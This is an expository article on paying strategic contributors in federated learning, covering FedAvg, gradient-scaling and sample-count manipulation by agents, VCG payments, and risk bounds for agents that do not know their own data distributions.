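# Paying Strategic Contributors in Federated Learning When They Do Not Know Their Own Data Distributions

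## Federated learning as a game between agents with different data

In federated learning, many parties train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its own data. Privacy law may forbid hospitals to share patient records, for example, but each hospital can train the shared model on its own records and send out only the resulting adjustments. The parties are called agents, and the coordinator that combines their adjustments is called the server. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google coined the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had mobile phones in mind, since the photos and messages on a phone are useful for training but often too private to upload.

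Federated learning depends on agents doing what the server asks. But an agent may benefit from not participating, contributing little, or distorting what it sends. Payments between the agents and the server can remove these incentives, and economists worked out decades ago how to set payments so that honesty is each participant's best choice. Their solution assumes that participants know exactly what they want, but an agent in federated learning has only a sample of the cases it cares about.

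### One round of training

A model is a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as $w$. The loss on one patient record measures how far the model's prediction lies from what actually happened to the patient. Hospital $k$'s loss $F_k(w)$ is the average over the $n_k$ records it holds. The aim of training is to find the $w$ that minimises a weighted average of the losses of all $K$ agents,

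$$F(w)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k F_k(w),$$

where the weights $p_k$ are non-negative and add up to one. McMahan and colleagues set $p_k=n_k/n$, each agent's share of all $n$ records, so a hospital with twice as many records counts twice as much.

The search for the minimum uses gradients. The gradient $\nabla F_k(w)$ has one entry for each parameter, namely the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss. In the simplest protocol, FedSGD (federated stochastic gradient descent), a round goes as follows:

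1. The server sends the current model $w_t$ to the agents.
2. Each agent computes the gradient $g_k=\nabla F_k(w_t)$ on its own data and returns it.
3. The server averages the gradients and updates the model, $w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\sum_k p_k g_k$, where $\eta$ is the step size.

The next round starts from $w_{t+1}$. When there are very many agents, the server calls on only a random fraction of them each time.

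In FedAvg (federated averaging), each agent takes many gradient steps on its own data between messages, perhaps passing through all its records several times in small batches, and returns the resulting model. The server then averages the models, $w_{t+1}=\sum_k p_k w_{t+1}^k$. If every agent takes just one step on its full data, this is the same as FedSGD, because the models all start from the same point and averaging them is equivalent to averaging the steps. The extra local work is meant to reduce communication, which is slow and expensive for phones. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than with synchronised gradient descent.

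If records were assigned to hospitals at random, each $F_k$ would equal $F$ on average, and every hospital would want roughly the same model. Statisticians call such data i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed). But real hospitals see different patients, and a model that works well for a children's hospital may work badly for a clinic in a retirement town. Their data are non-i.i.d., which means that each agent draws its records from its own local distribution, and $F_k$ can be an arbitrarily poor approximation of $F$.

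### Supplier and user

Each agent is both a contributor and a client, in the terms of Zhang, Wei and Berry's *Faithful Edge Federated Learning* (2021). *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (Procaccia, Shao and Shapira, 2025) lists computing, bandwidth, data curation and privacy risk among the burdens of contributing. Most research on incentives in federated learning has looked for ways to compensate agents for these burdens.

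As a client, the agent wants a model that predicts well on its own cases. Other agents' data help with that, but usually less than the same amount of its own would. Procaccia and colleagues measured the difference on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. They fixed the size of the training set, varied the share that came from the first of two agents, and trained a classifier, repeating this 100 times. The first agent's loss fell steadily as its share rose. A hospital therefore has a reason to join the federation and, once inside, to want more influence over the model than its weight $p_k$ allows. This is true even if the hospitals are not rivals. Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* that agents who care only about their own accuracy still come into conflict if their data differ.

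### What an agent can do

An agent's simplest move is to opt out and train alone. An agent that stays may supply fewer samples than it could, because it alone pays for its samples while every agent can use the resulting model.

An agent can also scale its gradients. If agent $k$ multiplies everything it sends by a constant $\gamma>1$ and the others are honest, the server minimises a sum in which $F_k$ has weight $\gamma p_k$ instead of $p_k$. Chakarov and colleagues illustrate this with four equally weighted agents and a model with a single parameter $x$. The agents' losses are $x^2$, $(x-1)^2+1$, $3(x-2)^2+2$ and $(x-0.5)^2+3$. If all four are honest, the server reaches $x=1.25$. Agent 1 would prefer $x=0$, and by tripling its gradients it lowers $x$ to about 0.94. This reduces its own loss from 1.56 to 0.88, but raises agent 3's loss from 3.69 to 5.39 and the average over the four agents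 from 2.47 to 2.62.

If the server weights agents by their sample counts, an agent can get the same effect by overstating its count, which the server cannot easily check. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients*. They ran a federation of 100 agents, with ten active in each round, and had one agent claim three times its true count. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, this lowered the shared model's accuracy by 2.58% under FedAvg and by 3.2% to 3.79% under three other training algorithms.

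Adding random noise to the gradients is a different kind of distortion, and agents do it for different reasons. Chen and Wang (2026), in *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents*, consider a firm that competes with the other agents and gains when their models get worse. Chakarov and colleagues add a more innocent reason, protecting the privacy of the underlying records.

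An agent's other moves depend on what the server asks for or rewards. If the server asks agents to describe their local distributions so that it can decide how many samples each should supply, an agent can misreport its distribution. If the server pays by the amount of data, an agent can fabricate some. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (Clinton, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) considers both crude random generation and synthetic records from modern generative models. If rewards depend on an agent's own report of its accuracy or costs, the agent's best strategy is to report the best possible result and skip the training, according to *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026). Secure hardware that certifies the computation might help, but it may be too demanding for phones and other small devices.

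### The vocabulary of mechanism design

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that designs rules under which self-interested participants produce a good collective outcome. In federated learning, a mechanism is a set of rules that turns the agents' messages into a model $w$ and a payment $\pi_k$ from each agent $k$ to the server. A negative $\pi_k$ means that the server pays the agent. Sign conventions vary across the literature. In *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (Alkarmi, Chen and Liu, 2026), a positive payment goes to the agent.

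The standard assumption about preferences is that they are quasi-linear, meaning that money simply adds to whatever else the agent cares about. Zhang and colleagues, who set the costs of contributing aside, have agent $k$ minimise

$$J_k=F_k(w)+\pi_k.$$

One unit of loss is then worth one unit of money, however large the loss already is. This is a strong assumption for a hospital, but setting payments requires a common scale, and that requires something like this assumption. Chakarov and colleagues use an equivalent formulation, in which an agent's utility is its reward from the final model minus its payment.

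A mechanism is strategyproof if truthful reporting is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best for each agent whatever the others do. Nash incentive compatibility is weaker, and requires only that truthful reporting be best for an agent when all the others are truthful. Clinton and colleagues use this weaker definition of truthfulness. In a strategyproof mechanism, a hospital doesn't need to consider whether the other hospitals are honest. Under Nash incentive compatibility, it must expect them to be honest to be sure that truthful reporting is its best choice, and there may be other equilibria in which everybody lies.

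Both definitions fit a participant who makes one report. In federated learning, an agent sends a gradient every round and may also help compute other agents' payments, so it has many more chances to deviate. Zhang and colleagues therefore require the mechanism to be faithful, meaning that no agent gains by departing from the prescribed algorithm in what it computes, reports or passes on.

Two further properties affect whether a mechanism can operate. Voluntary participation, or individual rationality, means that no agent is worse off inside the mechanism than it would be training alone. Alkarmi and colleagues adopt this standard. Budget balance means that payments between the agents and the server sum to zero. Weak budget balance allows the server to keep a surplus but never requires it to put money in.

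### The VCG payment

The classical way to encourage honest reporting is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves Mechanisms* (Milgrom, 2012) traces it to Vickrey's 1961 analysis of auctions and to Clarke's 1971 and Groves's 1973 work on public projects such as bridges. Its simplest case is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder gets the item but pays the second-highest bid, which is what the item would have been worth to the second-highest bidder. In general, each participant pays for the harm its presence does to everyone else, which Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* calls the "total damage that he causes the other players".

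For federated learning, suppose that each agent reports its whole loss function and that the server picks the model $w^o$ that minimises the weighted sum of the reported losses. Agent $k$ then pays the server

$$\pi_k=\frac{1}{p_k}\left[\sum_{j\neq k}p_jF_j(w^o)-\min_w\sum_{j\neq k}p_jF_j(w)\right].$$

The first sum is the other agents' weighted loss under the model the server chose. The second is the lowest weighted loss they could have had without agent $k$. Dividing by $p_k$ puts the difference on the same scale as agent $k$'s own loss. The bracket is never negative, since $w^o$ cannot give the others a lower weighted loss than the model that minimizes it.

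To prove that truthful reporting is optimal, let $C_k$ be the second sum. Agent $k$ cannot influence $C_k$, because it depends only on the other agents' reports.

1. If the server chooses $w$, agent $k$ bears $F_k(w)+\frac{1}{p_k}\left[\sum_{j\neq k}p_jF_j(w)-C_k\right]$ in loss and payment together.
2. This equals $\frac{1}{p_k}\left[\sum_{j}p_jF_j(w)-C_k\right]$, where the sum now includes agent $k$.
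3. A truthful report leads the server to the $w$ that minimises this very sum, so no other report can leave agent $k$ better off.

These steps hold even if the other agents misreport, so the mechanism is strategyproof and not just Nash incentive compatible.

The four agents from the gradient example can serve as a check. At the honest model, $x=1.25$, agent 1 has a loss of 1.5625 and pays 0.3125, for a total of 1.875. If it reports its loss as $3x^2$, which is equivalent to tripling its gradients, its true loss falls to 0.88 as before, but its payment rises to 1.58. Its total rises to 2.46, so exaggerating leaves it worse off. The honest outcome for all four agents is as follows.

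| Agent | Loss at $x=1.25$ | Payment to the server | Loss plus payment | Loss under the model the others would choose without it | Loss when training alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5625 | 0.3125 | 1.875 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0625 | 0.0125 | 1.075 | 1.09 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.6875 | 1.6875 | 5.375 | 8.75 | 2 |
| 4 | 3.5625 | 0.1125 | 3.675 | 3.81 | 3 |

Agent 3 pays by far the most because its losses are the steepest and it moves the model furthest from where the others want it.

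The last two columns show that the claim that VCG satisfies individual rationality is ambiguous. Singh and de Raaij (2026), in *The VCG Mechanism*, prove that no participant would do better by abstaining and accepting whatever the others choose, and this holds for all four agents. But a hospital that leaves a federation can train its own model instead of using the federation's, and in this example all four agents would have a lower loss if they did. The example understates the case for joining because it omits the main benefit, which is that more records make estimates more reliable. Even so, the standard VCG theorem does not by itself guarantee that agents will join voluntarily when they could train their own models.

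The payments are also only weakly budget balanced, because the four agents pay a total of 2.125 and the server keeps it. Chen and Wang criticize VCG-based schemes for this surplus and for needing a central server. The server cannot easily refund the money, because a refund that depended on an agent's own report would change the quantity that the proof relies on. In other settings, VCG payments can be too small. Nisan shows that they generally do not cover the cost of a public project such as a bridge, so a server that also had to reimburse hospitals for their computing could not rely on VCG payments to fund it.

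The proof also assumes that $F_k$ is the loss agent $k$ wants to minimise. A hospital can calculate its average loss over the patients in its records, but it wants the model for future patients.

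## What it means for an agent not to know its own distribution

Suppose that a hospital's past and future patients come from the same source, its local distribution $P_k$, which assigns a probability to every combination of a patient's features $x$ and outcome $y$. Let $\ell(w,x,y)$ be the loss of model $w$ on one such patient. Zhang and colleagues define the agent's expected risk $E_k$ as the average loss over the whole distribution, and call $F_k$, the average over its own records, its empirical risk:

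$$E_k(w)=\int \ell(w,x,y)\,dP_k(x,y),\qquad F_k(w)=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k}\ell(w,x_i,y_i).$$

The hospital wants a low $E_k$, but it would need to know $P_k$ to compute the integral. It has only a sample of records from $P_k$, so it can compute $F_k$ but not $E_k$. If a new housing development changes who comes to the hospital, the old records are no longer a sample from $P_k$, and even a million of them would not be enough to determine $E_k$.

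### How the two risks come apart

A hospital might predict readmissions using the same probability $w$ for every patient. The outcome $y$ is 1 if the patient returns within a month and 0 otherwise, and the loss is $(w-y)^2$. If the true readmission rate is $q$, the expected risk is $(w-q)^2+q(1-q)$, which is lowest at $w=q$. Suppose $q$ is 0.20, but only 15 of the 100 patients in the hospital's records returned within a month.

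| Model | Empirical risk | Expected risk |
|---|---|---|
| $w=0.15$ | 0.1275 | 0.1625 |
| $w=0.20$ | 0.1300 | 0.1600 |

In the hospital's records, 0.15 looks better than 0.20, although 0.20 would serve its future patients better. If the server asks which model it prefers, an honest hospital gives the wrong answer, and a payment that rewards honesty does not correct the error.

The hospital also underestimates its future loss. For a model fixed in advance, $F_k$ is correct on average. But training selects the model that best fits one sample, including its chance variation, so $F_k$ tends to be too low at the trained model. Over many samples of 100 patients, the trained model in this example would have an average empirical risk of 0.1584 and an average expected risk of 0.1616.

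Zhang and colleagues nevertheless have their agents minimise the sum of $F_k$ and the payment, and use $E_k$ only to analyse how well the agents do. The agents therefore act as if their records were the whole distribution. This reasonably describes a hospital with no other information, but a doctor who knows that last winter was unusually mild might trust the records less.

### How much the local records can miss

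Let $w_k^L$ be the model that minimises $F_k$, which is what the hospital gets by training alone. Zhang and colleagues give the following bound, which holds with probability $1-\delta$:

$$E_k(w_k^L)-\min_w E_k(w)\;\le\;\frac{L_\ell^2\,d\,\log(2d/\delta)}{4\mu n_k}.$$

The left side is the price of training on a sample instead of the distribution. In the readmission example it is 0.1625 − 0.1600 = 0.0025. The symbols on the right are:

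- $n_k$, the number of records.
- $d$, the number of parameters in the model.
- $\delta$, the chance of drawing a sample so unrepresentative that the bound fails.
- $L_\ell$, the length of the largest gradient that any single patient could produce at the trained model. It measures how hard one record can pull on the parameters.
- $\mu$, the minimum curvature of the loss. If the loss rises steeply on either side of its minimum, the data pin the parameters down more tightly.

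The gradient of $F_k$ is zero at $w_k^L$, so any gradient that $E_k$ has there is sampling error. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of $n_k$ bounded quantities is likely to be from its mean, and this limit shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n_k}$. Because the loss has curvature of at least $\mu$ everywhere, the excess risk is at most the squared length of the gradient divided by $2\mu$, and this bound shrinks like $1/n_k$.

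In the readmission example, $d=1$ and $\mu=2$. The largest gradient at $w=0.15$ comes from a patient who returns, and its length is $2\times 0.85=1.7$. With $\delta=0.05$, the bound is $1.33/n_k$. If the observed readmission rate stays at 15%, that is 0.0133 for 100 records, 0.0033 for 400 and 0.00013 for 10,000. Increasing the confidence by lowering $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the bound by only 44%.

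The constant in the formula is too small in some cases. If half of all patients return, $L_\ell$ is about 1 and the bound is $0.46/n_k$ at $\delta=0.05$. With many records, the excess risk is larger than this about 17% of the time, instead of at most 5%. Hoeffding's inequality depends on the full range of the gradients, which here run from −1 to 1, so the range is twice $L_\ell$. Multiplying the bound by four corrects it in this example and keeps the $1/n_k$ rate.

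The bound is also of little use for large models. Zhang and colleagues list ridge regression, regularised logistic regression and softmax classifiers as models that meet their assumptions. Neural networks do not meet them because their losses are not convex. Even if the formula did apply, neural networks have so many parameters that the bound would be too large to be useful. For example, a small image classifier in *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* has 21,840 parameters. With $L_\ell=\mu=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, an agent would need about 75,000 records to bring its bound below one.

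### What the server and the other agents do not know

Mechanism design usually assumes that each participant knows its own preferences but the server does not. Procaccia and colleagues treat local distributions the same way. Each agent knows its own distribution and reports it to the server, which uses the reports to decide how many samples each agent should supply.

In practice, the server in Procaccia and colleagues' scheme needs only the probability that each pair of candidate models disagrees on one of the agent's cases, rather than the agent's full distribution. They note that agents can estimate these probabilities locally. But if the true probability is 0.10, an estimate from 100 cases has a standard error of 0.03, so the agent is still uncertain about its own distribution. Their proof of strategyproofness compares reporting the true distribution with reporting a false one, but an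 agent with 100 cases can't be sure which it is doing.

An agent may also not know the other agents' distributions. A very large hospital could know its own $E_k$ almost exactly and still not know whether its patients resemble those of other hospitals, and more records of its own would not help. This uncertainty affects its decision to join, because the shared model is worth more to a hospital whose patients are typical. Zhang and colleagues assume that agents can estimate how typical they are from side information, which for a hospital might include published demographic statistics.

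Costs are a separate part of an agent's utility, alongside the model's loss. Procaccia and colleagues assume everyone knows the cost per sample, on the grounds that platforms often post prices for labels, meter computing and bandwidth, or fix rates by contract. Alkarmi and colleagues also give each agent a fixed cost per sample. These assumptions are sensible for labelling and electricity but less so for privacy, since a hospital is not billed for the risk of a leak.

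### Four ways to model partial knowledge

A hospital with 100 records knows something about its distribution. Researchers represent this knowledge in several ways, and the representation they choose determines what the server can sensibly ask for.

#### A prior over distributions

In one version of their model, Clinton and colleagues assume that the unknown distribution is drawn from a prior, a publicly known probability distribution over all the possibilities. The agent updates the prior with its records by Bayes' rule. It can then average $E_k(w)$ over the distributions it still considers possible, which gives it one number for each model and lets it rank them. One of their experiments, on yes-or-no data, uses a prior equivalent to having already seen two cases of each kind. With that prior and 15 readmissions among 100 patients, a hospital would choose $w=17/104\approx 0.163$.

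The server can ask the agent for its updated beliefs, or it can ask for the records and do the updating itself, as in Clinton and colleagues' mechanism. They point out that it is hard to write down a meaningful prior for images or text, and that even with a suitable prior the updating may take too much computation.

A prior can also connect agents whose distributions differ. In an appendix, Chakarov and colleagues analyse agents who each want to estimate their own mean, when these means vary around a common mean that nobody knows. Suppose there are two hospitals, the common mean has variance 1 around zero, each hospital's mean has variance 1 around the common mean, and each hospital's sample average has an error variance of 1. The first hospital's best estimate is then 0.625 times its own average plus 0.125 times the other's. If the first hospital had 100 times as many records, its weights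 would be 0.994 and 0.002. The smaller hospital therefore cannot fully work out its own preferences until it has seen the other's data. In the VCG proof, by contrast, each agent's loss function is fixed before anybody reports.

#### A confidence bound

The local-learning bound needs no prior. Its probability of $1-\delta$ is over the random draw of the hospital's records, and it is not a probability that $q$ takes any particular value. An agent with only this kind of knowledge can report what it computes from its records, such as a gradient, an empirical loss or a sample count. The server has to treat the report as an approximation whose error depends on $n_k$.

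An agent that does not know its own distribution still needs a rule for deciding whether to join the federation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it could compare the upper bound on its risk if it trains alone with the upper bound if it joins, and choose the option with the lower bound. They acknowledge that this option may not have the lower risk.

#### A set of possibilities without probabilities

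A hospital might know only that its readmission rate lies between 0.10 and 0.20. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, and it severely limits what strategyproof mechanisms can achieve. Every $w$ between 0.10 and 0.20 is the best model for some rate in the interval, so the hospital cannot truthfully name the model it wants, though it can truthfully report the interval or the records behind it.

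Getting a single answer also requires a decision rule. A hospital that guards against the worst case would choose $w=0.20$, because for any model in this interval the expected risk is highest when the readmission rate is highest. A hospital that considers all rates in the interval equally likely would choose 0.15. Two hospitals with the same records and interval can therefore want different models.

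Clinton and colleagues use the worst-case rule in the second version of their model. Each agent has a class of possible distributions and minimises its highest expected penalty over that class. The penalty comes from the mechanism, not from the trained model. The agents still submit datasets, but the server no longer needs a prior.

#### Knowledge gained over training rounds

If an agent keeps collecting data during training, its knowledge changes from round to round. In the model of Chakarov and colleagues, each agent draws a fresh sample from its local distribution in every round and sends the gradient for that sample. The agent cares about its expected loss, which they write as $F_i$ and which corresponds to $E_k$ in Zhang and colleagues' notation.

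An agent needs to know very little about its own distribution to report a gradient. At $w=0.15$, a patient who returns produces a gradient of −1.7 and one who does not produces a gradient of 0.3. If the true readmission rate is 0.20, the average is −0.10, which is the gradient of the expected risk. The hospital can therefore send a report that is correct on average without knowing the rate. If the server instead asked at the start for a full description of the hospital's distribution, the hospital could give a better answer later.

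The improvement could be large. Two of the three experiments in Chakarov and colleagues ran for 3,550 rounds. A hospital that began with 100 records and added one per round would end with 3,650, and its local-learning bound would be more than 36 times smaller. Their model does not describe how an agent's beliefs change, but their results hold even when an agent adjusts its exaggeration and noise in response to everything that has happened so far, as an agent that was learning might. In Zhang and colleagues' model, by contrast, each agent's dataset is fixed, so an agent learns nothing new about its own distribution from further rounds.

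### What the main models assume

| Work | What an agent knows about its own data or payoff | What it sends | Costs of contributing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | A fixed set of records from an unknown distribution, different for each agent | A gradient each round | Left out |
| Chakarov and colleagues | A fresh sample each round from an unknown distribution, different for each agent | A gradient each round | Can enter as a fixed upfront amount |
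| Clinton and colleagues | A set of records from one unknown distribution that all agents share, with either a public prior or a class of possible distributions | A dataset | None in the basic model; a known cost per sample in one application |
| Procaccia and colleagues | Its exact distribution of inputs, but not the rule that labels them correctly | Its distribution of inputs | Known cost per sample |
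| Alkarmi and colleagues | Its exact payoff, from a formula that depends on everyone's contributions | Proposed contributions and prices in one mechanism; only its own contribution in the other | Known cost per sample |
| *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* | A private signal about each task, such as a predicted label, but not the correct answer | A label, or the sign of a parameter change, for each task | Known cost of effort |

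In the model of Procaccia and colleagues, agents know which kinds of patients they see but not the correct diagnoses, and they require the trained model to be accurate under every labelling rule in a given class. Their uncertainty is a set of possible labelling rules without probabilities, and it does not extend to the local distribution. In *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement*, "knowledge-free" means that the server does not need to know how the agents' signals are distributed. Each agent's utility is its payment minus its effort, so agents have no stake in the model's quality and there is no $E_k$ for them to be uncertain about.

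Only Zhang et al. and Chakarov et al. study agents who have different distributions and do not know their own. When all agents share one distribution, as in Clinton et al., a hospital learns as much from another hospital's honest record as from one of its own. But if distributions differ, a hospital with few records can get more only from hospitals whose patients are unlike its own.

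## Why agents with atypical data leave or exaggerate their updates

When a hospital joins a federation, other hospitals' records reduce the error caused by its small sample, but they also pull the model towards patients unlike its own. If this pull adds more error on the hospital's own patients than the extra records remove, the hospital does better by training alone. It may do better still by staying and exaggerating its gradients, so that its own patients count for more.

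### The risk of joining

Zhang and colleagues derive a bound on an agent's excess risk when everyone in the federation is honest. Let $w^o$ be the model that minimises the weighted sum of the agents' empirical risks, and let $\bar P=\sum_j p_jP_j$ be the weighted average of their local distributions. Write $A$ for the constant $L_\ell^2 d\log(2d/\delta)/4\mu$ in the local-learning bound, so that training alone has an excess risk of at most $A/n_k$. Then, with probability $1-\delta$,

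$$E_k(w^o)-\min_w E_k(w)\;\le\;A\sum_j\frac{p_j^2}{n_j}+2\,\lVert P_k-\bar P\rVert.$$

The sum over agents is the estimation error. If each agent's weight is its share of all $n$ records, it equals $A/n$, so ten hospitals of equal size training together have a tenth of the estimation error each would have alone.

The other term measures how atypical the agent is. The distance $\lVert P_k-\bar P\rVert$ adds up the absolute differences between the agent's distribution and the average one over all possible patients. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if no kind of patient occurs in both. If 20% of a hospital's patients return within a month and the average is 25%, the distance is 0.05 for the patients who return plus 0.05 for those who don't, or 0.10. Collecting more records from the same hospitals in the same proportions does not reduce the distance.

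The proof has three steps:

1. The shared model is nearly the best one for the average distribution. Its excess risk there is at most the estimation error.
2. Evaluating the same model on agent $k$'s distribution instead of the average changes its expected loss by at most $\lVert P_k-\bar P\rVert$.
3. The lowest achievable expected loss also changes by at most $\lVert P_k-\bar P\rVert$ between the two distributions.

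Adding these gives the bound, in which the distance appears twice. Steps 2 and 3 hold if no single patient's loss exceeds 1, which Zhang and colleagues assume without stating.

### Who is tempted to leave

An agent can compare this bound with $A/n_k$, its bound for training alone. Suppose $A=100$ and the federation has 10,000 records in total. The table gives the bounds for a hospital whose patient data is at a distance of 0.02 or 0.10 from the other hospitals' average.

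| Hospital's records | Training alone | Joining, distance 0.02 | Joining, distance 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

Leaving lowers the bound only for the large, atypical hospital. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that ordinary federated learning discourages atypical agents with sufficiently large datasets.

They describe "sufficiently large" as having close to all of the federation's records. But if weights are proportional to sample counts, the agent's share of the records does not matter. Let $\Delta_k=\lVert P_k-P_{-k}\rVert$ be the distance between agent $k$'s distribution and the average of the others. The overall average already contains agent $k$ with weight $n_k/n$, so $\lVert P_k-\bar P\rVert=(1-n_k/n)\Delta_k$. The reduction in estimation error from joining is $A/n_k-A/n=(1-n_k/n)A/n_k$. The factor $(1-n_k/n)$ cancels, and leaving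 has the lower bound when

$$n_k>\frac{A}{2\Delta_k}.$$

In the table's example, the threshold is 500 records at a distance of 0.10 and 2,500 at a distance of 0.02, however many records the other hospitals have.

This comparison only makes sense for expected risk, because the benefit of joining is better performance on future patients. By definition, no model has a lower empirical risk on the hospital's own training records than the one it trains alone, so a hospital that judged models only on those records would never join without a payment.

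### Exaggerating instead of leaving

Suppose agent $k$ stays, multiplies every gradient by $\gamma>1$, and the others are honest. Its effective weight rises from $p_k$ to

$$\tilde p_k=\frac{\gamma p_k}{1+(\gamma-1)p_k},$$

and the other weights shrink in proportion. An agent with a weight of 0.10 gets 0.25 by tripling its gradients and 0.53 by multiplying them by ten. Zhang and colleagues obtain its risk bound by putting the new weights into the bound for joining:

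$$E_k(w_{k,\gamma})-\min_w E_k(w)\;\le\;A\sum_j\frac{\tilde p_j^2}{n_j}+2(1-\tilde p_k)\Delta_k.$$

At $\gamma=1$ this is the bound for honest participation. As $\gamma$ goes to infinity, $\tilde p_k$ approaches 1 and the bound approaches $A/n_k$, the bound for training alone. By exaggerating, an agent can therefore get as close as it likes to the result of leaving, or choose any point between that and honest participation.

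If weights are proportional to sample counts and $A$ stays fixed, setting the derivative to zero gives the best multiplier,

$$\gamma^*=\frac{1+(n-n_k)\Delta_k/A}{1-n_k\Delta_k/A},$$

as long as $n_k<A/\Delta_k$. With more records than that, the bound keeps falling as $\gamma$ rises. Between $A/(2\Delta_k)$ and $A/\Delta_k$ records, an agent would rather leave than be honest, but would rather exaggerate moderately than leave.

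The formula gives $\gamma^*>1$ whenever $\Delta_k>0$, so many agents who would never leave still have an incentive to exaggerate, though they may not gain much. In the earlier example, the hospital with 100 records and a distance of 0.02 would triple its gradients but lower its bound only from 0.0496 to 0.0492. The hospital with 1,000 records and a distance of 0.10 could lower its bound from 0.19 to almost 0.10.

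Zhang and colleagues illustrate this by simulating two agents, one with 50 samples and the other with 400. Each input $x$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and each label is $y=-2x+1$ plus noise from a normal distribution cut off at −3 and 3. Before the cut-off, the noise has mean 0 for the larger agent, and mean 0.1 in one case and 2 in the other for the smaller agent. They varied $\gamma$ for the smaller agent and compared its measured loss with the bound.

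With a mean of 0.1, both the loss and the bound were lowest at a $\gamma$ slightly above 1. With a mean of 2, the agent did best with an infinitely large $\gamma$, which is the same as training alone. The bound predicted the agent's best strategy well in both cases. Varying $\delta$ with $\gamma$ fixed at 3 made little difference to the bound, since $\delta$ enters only through a logarithm. These results show how distance affects the temptation to leave or exaggerate updates. They do not test whether a larger dataset increases it, because the atypical agent in this simulation is the one with few samples.

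### Exaggeration in two small examples

Chakarov and colleagues start with agents who each want to estimate their own mean. Agent $i$ draws one sample from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma^2$ and sends it to the server, which returns the average of the $N$ messages. If everyone is honest, agent 1, who has the largest mean, has an expected squared error of $(\mu-\mu_1)^2+\sigma^2/N$, where $\mu$ is the average of the true means. The first term is bias from the other agents' data, and the second is sampling noise.

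If agent 1 multiplies its sample by $c$, it moves the average towards its own mean but also amplifies its own noise. When $\mu_1(\mu_1-\mu)>\sigma^2/N$, its best choice is

$$c=\frac{\mu_1^2+N\mu_1(\mu_1-\mu)}{\mu_1^2+\sigma^2}>1.$$

For example, take four agents with means 2, 1, 1 and 0, each with a variance of 1. Agent 1 minimizes its expected squared error by multiplying its update by 2.4, which reduces that error from 1.25 to 0.64. This raises the error from 0.25 to 1.04 for agents 2 and 3, and from 1.25 to 3.44 for agent 4. The average error across the four agents rises from 0.75 to 1.54.

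Agent 4 is as atypical as agent 1, since both means are 1 away from the average, but it cannot benefit from multiplying its samples as agent 1 can. Its samples vary around zero, so multiplying them only adds noise. Agent 4 could still exaggerate its update by scaling its gradient, because the gradient depends on how far the current model is from the agent's data.

Chen and Wang analyse the gradient version, in a network where agents exchange models with their neighbours instead of a server. Each agent draws a fresh sample every round. After many rounds, an agent that multiplies its gradients by $a$ has its squared error multiplied by

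$$\left(\frac{N}{a+N-1}\right)^2.$$

An agent that triples its gradients reduces its error by 56% when there are four agents, but by only 4% when there are 100. With 100 agents, it would have to multiply its gradients by 101 to halve its distance from the final model. Sampling noise eventually averages out in this setting, so the agent always prefers a larger multiplier. When agents have only one sample each, noise limits how much they exaggerate.

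The second example in Chakarov and colleagues, described earlier, has four quadratic losses and no sampling noise. Agent 1, which wants $x=0$, triples its gradient and moves the optimum from $5/4$ to $15/16$. The table gives the losses of all four agents and shows what happens if agent 3, which wants $x=2$, responds by tripling its own gradient.

| Agent | Loss if all are honest, $x=1.25$ | Loss if agent 1 triples, $x\approx0.94$ | Loss if agents 1 and 3 triple, $x\approx1.39$ |
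|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | 0.88 | 1.94 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 3.69 | 5.39 | 3.11 |
| 4 | 3.56 | 3.19 | 3.80 |
| Average | 2.47 | 2.62 | 2.50 |

Agent 1's exaggeration also benefits agents 2 and 4, which want a lower $x$ too. But agent 3 loses 1.70, more than the 1.11 the other three gain in total. When agent 3 retaliates, agent 1 ends up worse off than if both had been honest.

### When everyone exaggerates

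If all four agents triple their gradients, the optimum returns to 1.25, because a common multiplier does not change where the gradients sum to zero. But it makes each training step three times as long. With a step size of 0.3, honest gradient descent reduces the distance to the optimum by 90% each round. When everyone triples their gradients, the distance grows by 70% each round and training diverges.

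No set of finite multipliers is an equilibrium, because agent 1 always gains by raising its multiplier to bring $x$ closer to 0, and agent 3 always gains by raising its own to pull $x$ back towards 2.

The mean-estimation game does have an equilibrium, which Chakarov and colleagues calculate in an appendix. The agents' means vary around a common mean with variance $v$, the common mean varies around zero with variance $v_0$, and each agent's sample average has an error variance of $s$. Each of the $N$ agents chooses its multiplier before seeing its data. In equilibrium they all choose

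$$c=\frac{v_0+v}{v_0+(v+s)/N}.$$

The multiplier is above 1 when $s<(N-1)v$, meaning sampling noise is small enough compared with the differences between agents. With five agents, $v_0=v=1$ and $s=10$, it is 0.625. Agents with data this poor shrink their reports because they know little about their own means and so have less reason to push for them.

With 100 agents and $s=4$, each agent multiplies its report by 1.90. An agent's expected squared error is then 1.96, compared with 1.03 if everyone is honest and 1.33 if the agent works alone, combining its own data with the prior. In this example, universal exaggeration leaves every agent worse off than working alone, even though honest averaging would leave it better off.

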